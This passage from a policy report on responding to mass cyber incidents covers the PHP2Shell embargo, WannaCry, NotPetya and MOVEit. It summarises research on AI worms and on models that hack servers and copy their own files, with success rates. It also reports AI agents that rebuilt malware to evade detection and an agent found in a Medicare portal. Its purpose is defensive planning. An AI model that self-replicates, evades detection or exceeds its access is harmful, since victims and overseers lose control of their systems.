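| 16 | One of the original researchers tells Chainguard, a supplier of ready-to-run software, that something is coming in PHP |
| 17 | An Amazon decoy records an attempt to use the flaws |
| 20, about 15:00 | The flaws' identification numbers spread online, with a wrong severity score and release time |
| 20, about 20:00 | Calif accidentally publishes a video of its attack working |
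| 20, 21:57 | OffSeq's decoys receive a request that looks like an attack |
| 21, 07:41 | Chainguard publishes software containing the fix |
| 21, 08:36 | GreyNoise's decoys record their first related scan |
| 21, about 14:00 | PHP's developers release the patches |

The order of these events doesn't show that one caused another. OffSeq's first suspicious request came two hours after the video, and GreyNoise's first scan came 55 minutes after Chainguard's release. But the program behind that scan labelled itself with one of the identification numbers, which had been public since the previous afternoon, so someone could have run it without seeing Chainguard's fix.

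Amazon discovered the attempt of 17 October only by going back through its records. Riley (2026), in *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says*, reports that Amazon does not know how the attacker learned of the flaws or whether the attack would have worked on a real server. The attacker could have got the details from someone inside the embargo or found the flaws independently. Either way, Amazon's disclosure helped responders, who then knew to search their logs from 17 October rather than from the day of the patch.

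### Chainguard's early release

The PHP Foundation complained that Chainguard had "disregarded weeks of work by many parties", and that attackers could study the fix while everybody else was still waiting for it. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, apologised for the stress but defended the decision. *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) sets out both sides and concludes that Chainguard was wrong.

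Lorenc gave three reasons for the early release. Chainguard had found the flaw independently on the night of 16 October, using its own tools and an AI model with a simple prompt, so Lorenc assumed that attackers could too. A lot of information was already public. And by the evening of 20 October, Lorenc said, several security companies in the group had confirmed attacks, which permits an early release under the usual guidelines. Lorenc also said that anyone could use the fixed software, not just Chainguard's customers.

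Nils Adermann, a PHP Foundation board member, replied that the companies had reported only attempts to probe and exploit the flaws, adding, "There were no confirmed exploits." He also said that Chainguard had acted without communicating with the PHP team, but Lorenc claimed to have notified the group at once.

Much of this dispute is about what counts as exploitation. CISA's standard includes failed attempts, so Amazon's records support Lorenc under it. Adermann requires a successful attack, and by that standard nobody had grounds to release early. The group could have agreed in August on the definition and on who had the authority to end the embargo.

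Even if Lorenc's account is accurate, the decision is hard to justify. It gave users of Chainguard's software about six hours' extra protection, but most PHP users get their software elsewhere and could not switch in that time. They gained nothing and were exposed to attackers who could now study the fix. The damage appears to have been small, since the PHP team knew of no working public exploit when the official patches came out, but Chainguard could not have known that in advance.

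### Whether the embargo worked

Whittaker thinks the embargo largely held, because the biggest web hosts got their fixes before the public announcement and no wave of break-ins followed. Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, concludes that the process almost succeeded but broke down "at the moment of truth".

They are judging different things. The embargo failed to keep the existence of the flaws secret, and at least one outsider seems to have known something about how to exploit them. But it kept a working exploit from circulating widely for ten weeks, while companies prepared fixes and blocking rules. That was its main purpose, so Whittaker's verdict is closer to the truth.

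The absence of mass break-ins is still weak evidence for the embargo. Defiant, which protects more than 5 million WordPress sites, had blocked over 74,000 attempts by 22 October and had not confirmed any break-ins. The blocking and the difficulty of the attack both helped. If the same embargo had covered a flaw as easy to use as the one in Log4j, the last five days could have been disastrous.

### From patch to exploit

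A patch reveals a flaw because anyone can compare the software before and after. The changed lines show where the mistake was, and any new checks suggest what an attacker could have done without them. With open-source software, the comparison takes minutes. If a company supplies only compiled programs, an analyst first has to translate machine code into readable code, which used to take specialists days. Dusch told Barnes that people can now turn either a patch or a compiled program into an exploit much faster.

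The published measurements cover different parts of this process.

| Measurement | Use of AI | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mandiant, flaws exploited in 2018 and 2019 | None likely | 63 days from patch to attack, on average |
| Mandiant, flaws exploited in 2023 | Not recorded | Five days, on average |
| VulnCheck, first half of 2025 | Not recorded | 32% of newly exploited flaws attacked by the day of publication |
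| Researchers Efi Weiss and Nahman Khayet, August 2025 | AI wrote the exploits | 10 to 15 minutes per exploit, for about a dollar |
| PHP2Shell, the start-up Tolmo | Not stated | A working exploit in under a day |
| PHP2Shell, attacks on 24 firewalls | Attacker used AI | Mostly two to three days after the patch |
| PHP2Shell, GreyNoise's decoys | Unknown | First success six days and 15 hours after publication |

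None of these fairly tests how much time AI saves. VulnCheck's figure includes flaws that attackers knew about before the patch, so it doesn't measure how quickly anyone can study a patch. Weiss and Khayet worked from published flaws in open-source software, and a laboratory demonstration is easier than an attack on a real server. A proper comparison would give the same patches to skilled people with and without AI.

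How hard a flaw is to exploit also matters a great deal. In 2021, one company saw a surge in scanning less than two hours after the Log4j flaw became public, even without AI agents. The PHP2Shell attackers had much better tools but took days to break in. The firewall attacks, which hit four countries according to Corvin's *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (2026), required an exploit for one specific product.

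Attackers start trying to exploit a flaw much sooner than they succeed. Cloudflare recorded thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the PHP announcement. Three-quarters of an hour after it, the count was in the tens of thousands, and by the two-hour mark it had reached the hundreds of thousands. A defender who waits to learn whether any attempt works may be compromised first. A company that takes three days to patch has two days to spare if attackers need five days to succeed, but is exposed for 66 hours if they need only six hours.

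### What could replace long embargoes

Some kinds of secrecy become more valuable when attackers can turn a patch into an exploit more quickly. If they need only six hours, it is very important that everyone can get the patch in the first hour, and companies can arrange that only if they prepare together before its release. But giving some users the fix before others, known as staged release, becomes more dangerous if attackers can get hold of it.

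A web host can protect thousands of customers by quietly updating its own servers without publishing the fix, although a customer with access to those servers might be able to copy the new program. Chainguard, by contrast, put the fix where anyone could download it. If exploits take only minutes to write, hosts can still patch early, but early public releases will have to stop.

Secrecy also protects less when outsiders can find the same flaw. The PHP mistakes had been in the code for more than a decade before at least five organisations found one or both of them within a few months. Chainguard needed one night, though it already knew there was something to find in PHP. Keeping a flaw secret for ten weeks is risky if criminals are running similar AI models over the same code. More care by companies would prevent leaks but not independent discovery.

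The number of flaws is also a problem. Lorenc said that Chainguard had been handling hundreds of disclosures like this one every day for three months. If each embargo took half a day's work at each of 100 companies, or 50 working days in all, a hundred embargoes a week would need 1,000 people working full time. Companies will have to save large embargoes for the few flaws that could cause a mass event, and fix the rest as quickly as they can.

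For those few flaws, developers could write the patch in private and limit the embargo to days. Companies like Cloudflare can apply blocking rules on their own equipment before the patch is published, but this protection is temporary because attackers may find a way around the rules. The Cyber Safety Review Board suggested that projects developed in public issue warnings at the same time as the patch, so that attackers who watch the code get no head start.

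Then the patch has to reach people quickly. Amazon wants organisations to set deadlines in hours for fixing critical flaws on internet-facing systems, rather than the seven or 30 days many now allow. Web browsers come close to this because they update themselves. Servers are harder to update automatically because patches take time to test and a bad one could stop a hospital's booking system. Many organisations could still accept automatic security patches on ordinary websites, where a broken page does less harm than a break-in. Owners of old equipment that nobody can patch will need to disconnect it or put a protective system in front of it.

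### Who still passes on warnings

The organisations and laws that supported sharing in America are weaker than they were during Log4j, just as warnings need to travel faster.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some lawsuits, including antitrust claims, when they share details of threats with the government or one another. It lapsed for six weeks from 1 October 2025 and for three days from 31 January 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). The current extension expires on 11 December 2026. In November, Starks (2026) reported in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* that the House of Representatives' version of the annual defence bill would renew the law for ten years, but the Senate's would not. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs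 the committee responsible, will support a long renewal only if it also restricts government pressure on social media companies.

Companies can still share without the law, but they lose its protection for anything new they share. In a letter to Congress, 35 business groups argued that the speed of sharing depends on legal certainty. Michael Daniel, who runs the Cyber Threat Alliance, a threat-sharing group for security companies, has seen little change so far. But in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), he said the uncertainty may have put off organisations that were thinking of starting to share or sharing more. Established members have lawyers and are used to sharing, but the response to a mass event also depends on reports from organisations that have never shared anything, such as a housing association.

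Daniel was more concerned about federal staffing and money. CISA has issued fewer alerts, and the US standards agency now adds explanations to only some of the vulnerabilities in its public database. A separate rule will require operators of critical infrastructure to report incidents. It missed its legal deadline of October 2025 and has been under White House review since 1 October 2026.

MS-ISAC, the sharing centre for American states, cities and school districts, also lost its federal support on 30 September 2025, when CISA ended its funding agreement with the nonprofit that runs the centre. The centre then began to charge its members. A small school district is less able to afford the fee than a big state, and less likely to have another source of warnings.

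The Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board in January 2025, while the Board was investigating Chinese break-ins at American telephone companies. The Board had published three reviews by then. Its account of Log4j includes classified evidence and testimony from rival companies. The fullest account of how the PHP2Shell embargo broke comes from the PHP Foundation, which was a party to the dispute.

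### What AI developers share

AI companies share what their records reveal about attacks with several audiences, mostly when they choose to.

Anthropic notified victims of the GTG-1002 spying campaign, worked with the authorities and published an account of the campaign. The account explained how the attackers had fooled Claude, but it gave no file fingerprints or network addresses that other organisations could look for. Publishing those details might have warned the attackers or identified a victim. Sending them privately to sector sharing centres would avoid most of that risk.

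In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies that includes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities with each other. This could help when an attacker who loses an account with one company opens one with another, but outsiders have no good way to judge how much the members share.

Companies have less practice at sharing what their own agents have done. OpenAI opened its agents' records to outside investigators after the attack on Hugging Face, but Australia waited 84 days to learn about the agent in its Medicare portal. OpenAI now promises to notify victims quickly, but it still decides what counts as an incident.

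Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The definition focuses on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so it might not cover an agent that broke into another company's server without hurting anyone. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets a five-day limit for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model. Even five days is far too long for responders who want to know whose agent is currently on their network.

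Fear of lawsuits may discourage voluntary reports. Experts told the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, that uncertainty about liability was a major reason companies hesitated to share information about AI tools. The office also noted in its November 2026 report that the 2015 law predates generative AI. Daniel thinks the law's existing definitions could cover much of what AI companies need to share, but would like Congress to add newer threats to them, such as distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model by training another on its answers.

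Even with a new definition, an AI company that finds its agents in 300 organisations would still need current contact details to warn them all. Each warning should include what the agents touched, when, and whether they left anything running. National agencies and sector sharing centres already hold many of these contact details. They could pass on the warnings within hours if the AI company called them first, but someone has to fund staff to answer the calls.

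## Stopping the spread and restoring systems

A warning helps only if the people who receive it can still stop the attack. They have to contain it and restore the damaged machines, usually in that order, because a restored machine on an infected network may get infected again.

### From one machine to all of them

Responders can contain an attack at a single laptop, at every infected computer in the world, or at several points in between.

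| Means | Who can do it | What it stops | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolating one machine | Its owner | Spread from that machine | Every other infected machine |
| Disconnecting a network | The organisation | Traffic in and out | Spread between the machines inside |
| Filtering at a hosting or security provider | The provider | Recognisable attacks on all its customers | Attacks that the filter misses, and everyone who is not a customer |
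| Seizing or redirecting the attacker's servers | Police, researchers, internet companies | The attacker's control over infected machines | Malware that spreads without orders |
| Disabling the malware everywhere | Whoever finds a weakness in it | New harm from that version | Altered versions, and files already locked |

The methods lower in the table reach more victims, but they work only if the attacks have something in common. A technician can unplug an infected laptop without knowing anything about the malware, but Cloudflare could filter PHP2Shell attacks only because it knew roughly what they looked like. Even then, its temporary rules helped only some customers (Greig, 2026, *Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities*).

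Researchers can sometimes redirect malware's traffic away from an attacker's servers without the police. Malware often contacts a web address for instructions, and if the attacker never registered that address or let it expire, anyone can buy it. A researcher who buys it can point it at their own server, called a sinkhole, and record every infected machine that connects. Marcus Hutchins, who writes as MalwareTech, says in *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017) that he had registered several thousand such addresses in the previous year. He used the records to warn victims, and he looked for weaknesses in the malware that he might be able to exploit by controlling the address.

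### The WannaCry kill switch

Hutchins was following this routine on 12 May 2017 when he stopped WannaCry by accident. He came back from lunch at about 2:30 pm, got a copy of the malware from another researcher and saw it try to contact an unregistered web address. He registered the address, expecting only to count infections.

WannaCry tried to connect to that address before locking any files. It closed if the connection succeeded and otherwise continued the attack. Every copy of that version used the same address, so one registration stopped it from locking new machines around the world.

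At first, nobody understood what had happened. An analyst at Cisco's Talos group asked Hutchins for the sample but could not get it to run. At about 6:23 pm, Hutchins asked an employee to check the code, and five minutes later the employee reported that registering the address had caused the malware to lock computers. A researcher at another firm had just posted the opposite on Twitter. Hutchins ran the malware again and nothing happened. He then blocked its connection to the address, and it locked his test machine.

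Virus Bulletin's *The WannaCry kill switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero* (2017) points out that researchers register such addresses so often that somebody was bound to register this one. It was lucky, though, that registering it stopped the worm. Hutchins thinks the attackers never meant the address as an off switch. Some of the closed systems in which researchers study malware answer every web request, even for addresses that do not exist, and the attackers probably wanted WannaCry to shut down when running in such a system. Another malware family, Necurs, ran the same check with five random addresses, and registering one of those would have achieved nothing.

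The switch was also fragile, because it worked only while an infected machine could reach Hutchins's servers. Those servers were near capacity because they were also handling traffic from another large group of infected computers. If they had stopped responding, WannaCry would have started locking machines again. A hospital that cut its internet connection but left its internal network running would also have lost the protection, because any copy of the malware already inside could no longer reach the servers. Disconnecting was still a reasonable choice that afternoon, because nobody knew about the switch yet.

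Hutchins warned that the attackers could remove the check and try again. On 15 May, Check Point Research's *WannaCry* (2017) reported a new version with a different address. Check Point registered that address too, and infected machines were contacting it about once a second. A version with no check would have left patching and disconnection as the only defences.

### How NotPetya outran its victims

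Nobody found a switch that would stop NotPetya worldwide. It used the accounting program M.E.Doc to infect most companies operating in Ukraine (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020, *Pirates without Borders*). The malware then spread from the Ukrainian offices of international companies through their networks to the rest of the world, apparently further than the attackers intended.

NotPetya combined two tools. EternalBlue, which hackers had leaked from an American intelligence agency in April 2017, exploited the same Windows flaw as WannaCry. Mimikatz searched an infected machine's memory for administrators' passwords, and a password found on a single unpatched machine could give access to hundreds of patched ones.

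No person had to direct any of this, so victims had very little time to react. If the number of infected machines in a company doubles every minute, one machine becomes 1,024 after ten minutes and 32,768 after fifteen. A company with 45,000 computers would save about 98% of them by disconnecting them from one another after ten minutes, but only 27% by doing so after fifteen. Finding out who is allowed to give the order can easily take five minutes, so somebody on every shift needs that authority in advance.

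The attackers had kept no keys that could unlock the files, so victims had to restore their data from backups or do without it. Crosignani and colleagues compiled the losses that eight listed companies reported.

| Company | Reported loss | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Merck | $670 million | Manufacturing, research and sales stopped; it could not supply some vaccines |
| FedEx | $400 million | Its TNT Express business was still doing some work by hand six weeks later |
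| Maersk | $300 million | Ports and shipping worked on paper |
| Mondelez | $180 million | Food deliveries broke down; investigation and restoration cost $84 million |
| Reckitt Benckiser | $117 million | Production, shipping and invoicing stopped at several sites |
| Nuance | $92 million | Hospitals lost a dictation service; restoration cost $24 million |
| Beiersdorf | $43 million | Sites had no email for days |
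| WPP | $15 million | Loosely connected systems limited the damage |

WPP's small loss suggests that dividing a network in advance works better than disconnecting it in a hurry, but this is only one case, and an advertising company has no factories or ports to stop. Restoration made up 47% of the total cost at Mondelez and 26% at Nuance, which both itemized their costs. Most of the rest was lost sales, so a similar company could reasonably spend much more on rebuilding if that ended the outage sooner.

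### Rebuilding Maersk

NotPetya nearly left Maersk unable to rebuild its network. A large Windows network depends on domain controllers, servers that hold a directory of every user and computer and check each login. According to The Cipher Brief's *Ruminations on the most devastating cyber attack in history*, NotPetya ruined about 150 of Maersk's domain controllers, and the company had no backups. Maersk then found one intact copy in an office in Ghana, where a power cut had taken the machine offline just before the attack.

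Maersk's many copies of the directory protected it against the failure of one machine, but not against malware that could reach them all. Without the Ghanaian copy, which a power cut had kept offline, staff would have had to recreate the accounts and permissions of a company working in more than 120 countries. A copy on a disconnected disk would have given the same protection, and required only the disk and someone's time to update it.

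Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, said at Davos that after NotPetya the company installed 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days, according to ITPro's *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack*. Snabe said this would normally take at least six months, CIO Dive reported, and that Maersk's volume fell by only 20% in the meantime. Staff handled the other 80% by hand, which is an argument for keeping paper forms and people who know how to use them.

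Deloitte's *Delivering sustainable transformation*, an account by the firm that Maersk hired, gives larger figures of more than 60,000 infected PCs and five weeks to rebuild the whole IT estate. Both versions can be true if the ten days covered only the systems that Maersk needed most. Both sources may have wanted to make the recovery sound impressive, but a company planning for a similar attack should budget for five weeks.

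### Many rebuilds at once

Deloitte had people at Maersk within hours, and its team grew to more than 130, working in shifts around the clock. The imaginary country has 40 response teams, 10 of them free. If each team has five people, one rebuild on this scale would need 26 teams, and two would need 52, more than the country has.

The companies that NotPetya hit were rich and had long-standing relationships with large consulting firms. A hospital that needed the same specialists that week would probably have been outbid. People who can restore a damaged directory service are especially scarce, and little else can restart until they finish.

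When two victims need the same team, splitting it equally is often a mistake. If each rebuild takes the whole team five weeks, splitting the team means that both victims finish after ten weeks. When the whole team helps one victim and then the other, the first finishes after five weeks and the second still finishes after ten. The second victim needs some help immediately, at least to keep dangerous equipment safe and preserve its backups, but the team should do most of the work for one victim at a time.

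Equipment can run short too. NotPetya destroyed data rather than hardware, so victims could wipe and reuse many machines, but they needed clean laptops to work from in the meantime. If a national supplier can deliver 2,000 laptops a day and three companies each want 10,000, the last delivery arrives on day 15. Each company could get by for longer if its first few hundred laptops went to people whose work others depend on, such as payroll staff and the engineers doing the rebuild. Companies that keep a small stock of prepared laptops do not have to wait for a delivery.

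### What the customers lost

NotPetya also harmed companies it never infected. Crosignani and colleagues, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and the Federal Reserve Board, used a database of business relationships to identify 233 customers and 320 suppliers of the eight companies it hit. They compared the profits of these customers and suppliers from 2014 to 2018 with those of similarly sized firms in the same country and industry.

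Their example compares two American makers of medical equipment, one that ships with Maersk and one that ships with Evergreen Marine. If the two companies' profits move together until NotPetya and then fall only at Maersk's customer, the attack is the most likely cause. The method is convincing here because an American shipping customer could hardly have influenced whether Maersk had an office in Ukraine.

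Customers' annual operating profits, as a share of their assets, fell by 1.3 percentage points, about a quarter of the typical level. The total drop was $7.3 billion, four times the $1.8 billion that the eight companies reported for themselves. The customers made up the shortfall by spending cash reserves and borrowing more, without cutting jobs or investment. The effect on suppliers was too small to distinguish from zero, perhaps because they could sell to other buyers.

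The $7.3 billion estimate is very uncertain. *Biggest cyberattack ever caused $15 billion loss to customers* (Roland, 2020) reported that the study's first version put the figure at $15 billion. The later estimate's margin of error runs from about $1 billion to $14 billion. Some of the lost profit may also have gone to competitors in the comparison group, which would make the gap between the two groups larger than the loss to the economy. There is good evidence that customers lost a great deal, but the "four times" figure should not be applied to other attacks.

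Customers with at least five suppliers in the affected industry showed no drop in profits, while those with one to four lost 2.9 percentage points. When deciding whose rebuild to prioritize, a government should therefore ask which victims' customers have no alternative supplier. If AI agents attacked several shipping companies in the same week, even customers with five suppliers might have none able to deliver, so losses could grow faster than the number of victims.

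### Switching off as a precaution

Some organisations disconnect before anyone attacks them. Hundreds of websites, including services run by Nintendo and several governments, went offline on 21 October 2026 because taking a server off the internet was the surest protection until the PHP2Shell patches arrived that afternoon.

The Netherlands went further than most countries. It suspended DigiD, which residents use to log in to government services, and two of its main public portals, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *PHP security flaws force a global reckoning over website shutdowns* (2026). The Dutch cyber security centre took down its own website, so people had to find its advice on the emergency elsewhere. An agency that expects to give advice in an emergency should keep a plain text page on a separate system.

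Taking a server offline protects it from outsiders who have not yet got in, but does nothing about those who already have, and attempts to use the PHP flaws had begun days earlier. How much disruption it causes depends on what else people can use. Shoppers can go to another shop, but people can't get Dutch government services elsewhere, and closing DigiD blocks many services that don't have the flaws themselves.

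Britain's National Cyber Security Centre treated a shutdown as the last step. It told organisations to find affected systems and patch them, starting with those that face the internet. If they could not patch, they should apply the developer's temporary protections, and consider going offline only if applying those would take too long. This is good general advice, but for most of 21 October there was no patch to install, so organisations had fewer options.

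The Dutch shutdown probably prevented few break-ins, since countries that kept more services running did not suffer a wave of them either. Officials could not have known this at the time. Jake Knott of the security firm watchTowr told Greig that nobody had yet exploited the flaws successfully, but that he didn't expect this to last. The patch was also due within a day, and a shutdown that short is much easier to justify than an open-ended one.

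AI could make such shutdowns too frequent to be practical. If it helps researchers find a flaw of this kind every week, an organisation that closes for a day each time will be offline for 14% of the year. The organisation would do better to pay for filtering, or to build a reduced version of its website that can stay up while staff repair the rest.

#### When to come back

An organisation should return to service once it has installed the patch, confirmed that the server is running the new version, and looked for signs of an earlier break-in. MoveTheNeedle.news reports that minimal patches were available as source code for the unsupported versions 7.4, 8.0 and 8.1. Somebody still had to turn that code into a working program, which a small organisation would usually have to leave to its web host.

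After patching, extra time offline reduces the risk only if someone uses it to investigate. For example, closing might cost a shop £5,000 a day, and a break-in might cost it £200,000. If there is a 1% chance that an intruder is already in its systems, a day of checking while closed can prevent at most £2,000 of expected harm, so the shop should reopen and check its logs while it trades. If the logs contain a strange account and the chance looks more like 10%, a day of checking while closed could prevent up to £20,000, so the shop should stay closed.

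### Attackers who change their tools and come back

AI agents weaken the broadest containment measures first, because those measures rely on features the attacks share. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian spying operation that targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Its agents monitored whether security products detected its malware. When one did, the agents altered and rebuilt the malware until the product no longer detected it, with little work by the human operators.

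This is better evidence of adaptation than the cases in which agents gave up on one target and tried another. A new detection rule would have helped defenders only until the tools were rebuilt, and no single web address would have switched them all off. Anthropic does not say how long the rebuilding took, and claims only that attackers can "at least in theory" move faster than defenders.

The operation's methods of entry were less varied. It mainly tricked people into approving a sign-in to their cloud email, and an organisation can restrict that kind of sign-in whatever the malware looks like. Responders facing agents should therefore spend less effort on blocking particular programs and more on closing the routes those programs use.

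The attackers in the same operation used AI to register their own devices in victims' cloud accounts, which could let them return during a rebuild. A company could wipe every laptop, as Maersk did, and the attackers' devices would still be registered afterwards. Another group that Anthropic described collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, which let a holder skip the password, from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours. Before reconnecting anything, responders need to reset passwords, revoke tokens and remove the attackers' registered devices, as well as clean the machines.

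Engineers rebuilding at Maersk's scale will almost certainly miss something. If each of 4,000 rebuilt servers has a 1 in 1,000 chance of still giving the attacker a way in, the chance that all of them are clean is 0.999⁴⁰⁰⁰, or about 2%. A human attacker might take days to notice that one of the old ways in still works, while an AI agent could try them all every few minutes. Nobody has documented an agent forcing its way back into a network throughout a rebuild, but the precaution is the same as for a patient human attacker. Engineers build the new network separately, move systems into it one at a time, and watch each for a while before adding the next.

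### Cutting off the model

When an attacker's agents run on an AI company's service, the company can stop them at every victim at once by closing the attacker's account, however different the agents' tools are. This is the nearest thing such a campaign has to WannaCry's kill switch, but it exists by design, and attackers could not remove it with a small change.

Cutting off the agents' access to the AI model stops only their planning. Malware they have already installed keeps running, and a human attacker can carry on with the stolen passwords. The AI company's records may help victims more than the cut-off, because they can show which organisations the agents entered, which accounts they created and where they sent the data. Teams rebuilding their systems need this information. Anthropic says it passed information from its cases to authorities and other companies where appropriate.

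In the disclosed cases, cutting off attackers' access to AI has been slow compared with the attacks. Anthropic took ten days to map the GTG-1002 campaign, though it banned accounts as it found them. In a 2026 case, criminals suspected of links to the ShinyHunters extortion group stole a company's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks, during which they broke into a French retail chain and other targets. In another break-in, the same network of criminals went from one stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

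Anthropic's account covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, but generally does not give the time from detection to ban. Without that figure, outsiders cannot tell whether the company is getting faster. Every AI company could easily publish it, and it would show how useful they are in an emergency better than a count of banned accounts does.

When a provider cancels a stolen key, it also stops the work of the customer who owns it, which might be a hospital or a response firm. Providers could reduce the harm by offering a new key at the same time, or by blocking only the activity that looks like an attack. They also need to act together against attackers who use several companies' models, as the attacker behind the South Korean bank thefts did.

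None of this applies to a model that the attacker runs privately. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the files needed to run it, so anyone can download a copy, and the developer cannot switch it off. If the attacker rents computers to run the model, the company that owns them can disconnect them and may have some records. If the attacker uses their own machines, the police have to find them. If the model runs on machines hijacked from victims, each victim has to notice and disconnect its own.

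### AI software that spreads by itself

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built that last kind of attack in the laboratory. They released a worm, malware that copies itself from machine to machine, on an isolated network of 33 computers and smaller devices. Unlike WannaCry, which broke into every machine the same way, this worm used an open-weight model to examine each target and work out an attack for it. It ran the model on the more powerful machines it had taken over, so it didn't rely on an AI company and had no central server that anyone could seize.

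In 15 seven-day runs, the worm copied itself to an average of 20.4 of the 33 machines. It also read public security notices and used them to exploit three flaws that became known only after the model's training ended. Patching any one flaw would have left the worm's other paths open.

The researchers had filled the network with common weaknesses, and no defenders were trying to stop the worm, so the 62% is not a forecast for a real company. The worm was also slow, taking over a new machine about every eight hours, while WannaCry reached more than 200,000 computers within days. A worm that slow gives people time to respond if they notice it. The researchers deliberately left out any attempt to hide the worm.

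Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, tested whether a model could break into a server, copy all its own files there and start the copy running. The best of their open-weight models succeeded in a third of attempts. In one demonstration, it spread through three servers in three countries in 2 hours and 41 minutes after a single instruction. Each server had one easily exploited flaw and no defences.

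These figures give a rough idea of how fast responders would have to be. A worm grows only if the average copy makes more than one new copy before somebody removes it. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, a copy needs about 1/p attempts to replace itself. At 33% that is three attempts, and at the demonstration's pace of 54 minutes each, responders would have to remove the average copy within about 2 hours and 40 minutes. When the copies had to launch the next attack themselves, other models succeeded in only 3 of 48 runs (6%), which would give responders about 15 hours. Real targets are harder to attack, which would give responders more time, but models are improving. In a version of the test where the model copied another model's files, Claude Opus 4 succeeded in 6% of attempts, and Opus 4.6, released nine months later, in 81%.

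Sceptics expect the size of AI models to limit such worms. An expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* thinks the most powerful models can't feasibly spread this way because of the computing resources they need. Moving hundreds of gigabytes across a company network should also set off alarms, which is a good reason to watch for large unexplained transfers. These limits are less reassuring for small models or unmonitored networks.

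Household devices are the clearest example of such networks. *AI worms could spread across your smart devices, Anthropic warns* (Arntz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers ran a small Google model across 15 cheap Android TV boxes and estimated that small models might be months away from spreading on such devices. The researchers did not show a model doing this. Their tests used simulated devices with an unprotected way in, and no model was both capable enough to spread and small enough to run on the hardware. Varun Chandrasekaran of the University of Illinois considers people who use AI to improve their attacks a bigger threat for now.

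Two other kinds of worm would be easier to contain in one respect. *AgentWorm* (2026) describes harmful instructions that pass from one AI agent to another on a shared platform and survive a restart. The platform's operator may be able to filter these messages for everyone. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms* considers how AI could help people write a very powerful exploit for a conventional worm. Such a worm could spread as fast as NotPetya, but every copy would rely on the same flaw, so one patch would still protect against that exploit.

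*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that dividing networks, cancelling stolen passwords, isolating machines and patching all still block the paths that adaptive attacks take. These methods are at the top of the containment table, and each owner has to carry them out separately. A company with a security team can do that, but the owner of an infected TV box will probably never know they need to, so their internet provider may have to disconnect it.

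## Handling mass data theft, extortion and notification

Backups can replace files that an attacker has locked or wiped, but they can't undo a theft. The victim's systems usually keep running afterwards, so the victim may notice nothing until the thieves get in touch. Most of the response then consists of reading to work out which files the thieves took, whose data the files contain and where those people live now. Somebody then has to notify those people and the right authorities. This work goes only a little faster when many incidents share a cause, because every victim has different files.

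### How Cl0p carried out the MOVEit thefts

According to Emsisoft, the criminal gang Cl0p had already attacked three other file-transfer products. It probably had a way into MOVEit for nearly two years before using it. Kroll's *Clop Ransomware Likely Sitting on MOVEit Transfer Vulnerability (CVE-2023-34362) Since 2021* (2023) describes traces of tests in clients' logs from July 2021 and April 2022. Somebody seems to have typed the commands by hand in 2021, while a program sent them in 2022. The commands fetched a number that identifies each MOVEit customer, so the gang could tell whose servers it had reached. It ran the same checks on 15, 16 and 22 May 2023.

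The thefts began on Saturday 27 May, during the Memorial Day weekend, when many American offices had few staff on duty. A customer reported strange activity to Progress Software the next day, according to Insurance Journal, but the company did not warn customers until the first working day after the holiday. It released a patch a day later, when the gang's automated attack had been running for four days.

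In early June, Cl0p claimed responsibility and told MOVEit customers to email it before 14 June or see their data published. It said it had information on hundreds of companies (Insurance Journal, 2023). Extortion gangs normally contact their victims, but this time companies had to find out for themselves whether the threat applied to them.

Victims kept coming forward for more than a year. The counts below appeared in Computer Weekly's *One month after MOVEit*, Insurance Journal, SecurityWeek's *Nearly 1,000 Organizations, 60 Million Individuals Impacted by MOVEit Hack* and Emsisoft's tally.

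| Date | Organisations | People |
|---|---|---|
| Early July 2023 | Nearly 300 | At least 17 million |
| 6 August 2023 | 597 | 39.7 million |
| 24 August 2023 | 988 | About 59.2 million |
| 28 June 2024 | 2,773 | 95,788,491 |

Emsisoft compiled the latest count of MOVEit victims from American states' breach notices, company filings, other public statements and Cl0p's website. TechTarget treats the count as an estimate because criminal groups' claims are unreliable. The count includes some people more than once, such as those whose pension fund and health insurer both lost their data. It also leaves out organisations whose breaches never became public. American organisations make up 78.9% of the total, but many American states publish breach notices, so Emsisoft probably missed more victims in other countries.

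### Fifteen months from theft to letter

One of the best-documented delays affected patients of Medicare, the American public health insurance scheme mainly for older people. CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, pays a contractor called WPS to handle some claims, and WPS used MOVEit. This put patients three steps away from the company whose software had the flaw. CMS (2024) published the dates.

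| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 to 31 May 2023 | Somebody copies files from WPS's MOVEit server |
| Early June 2023 | WPS installs the patch; its investigation that year finds no evidence of theft |
| May 2024 | Acting on new information, WPS checks again with a security firm and discovers the copying |
| 8 July 2024 | WPS finds personal data in some of the files and tells CMS |
| 6 September 2024 | CMS announces letters to 946,801 patients |

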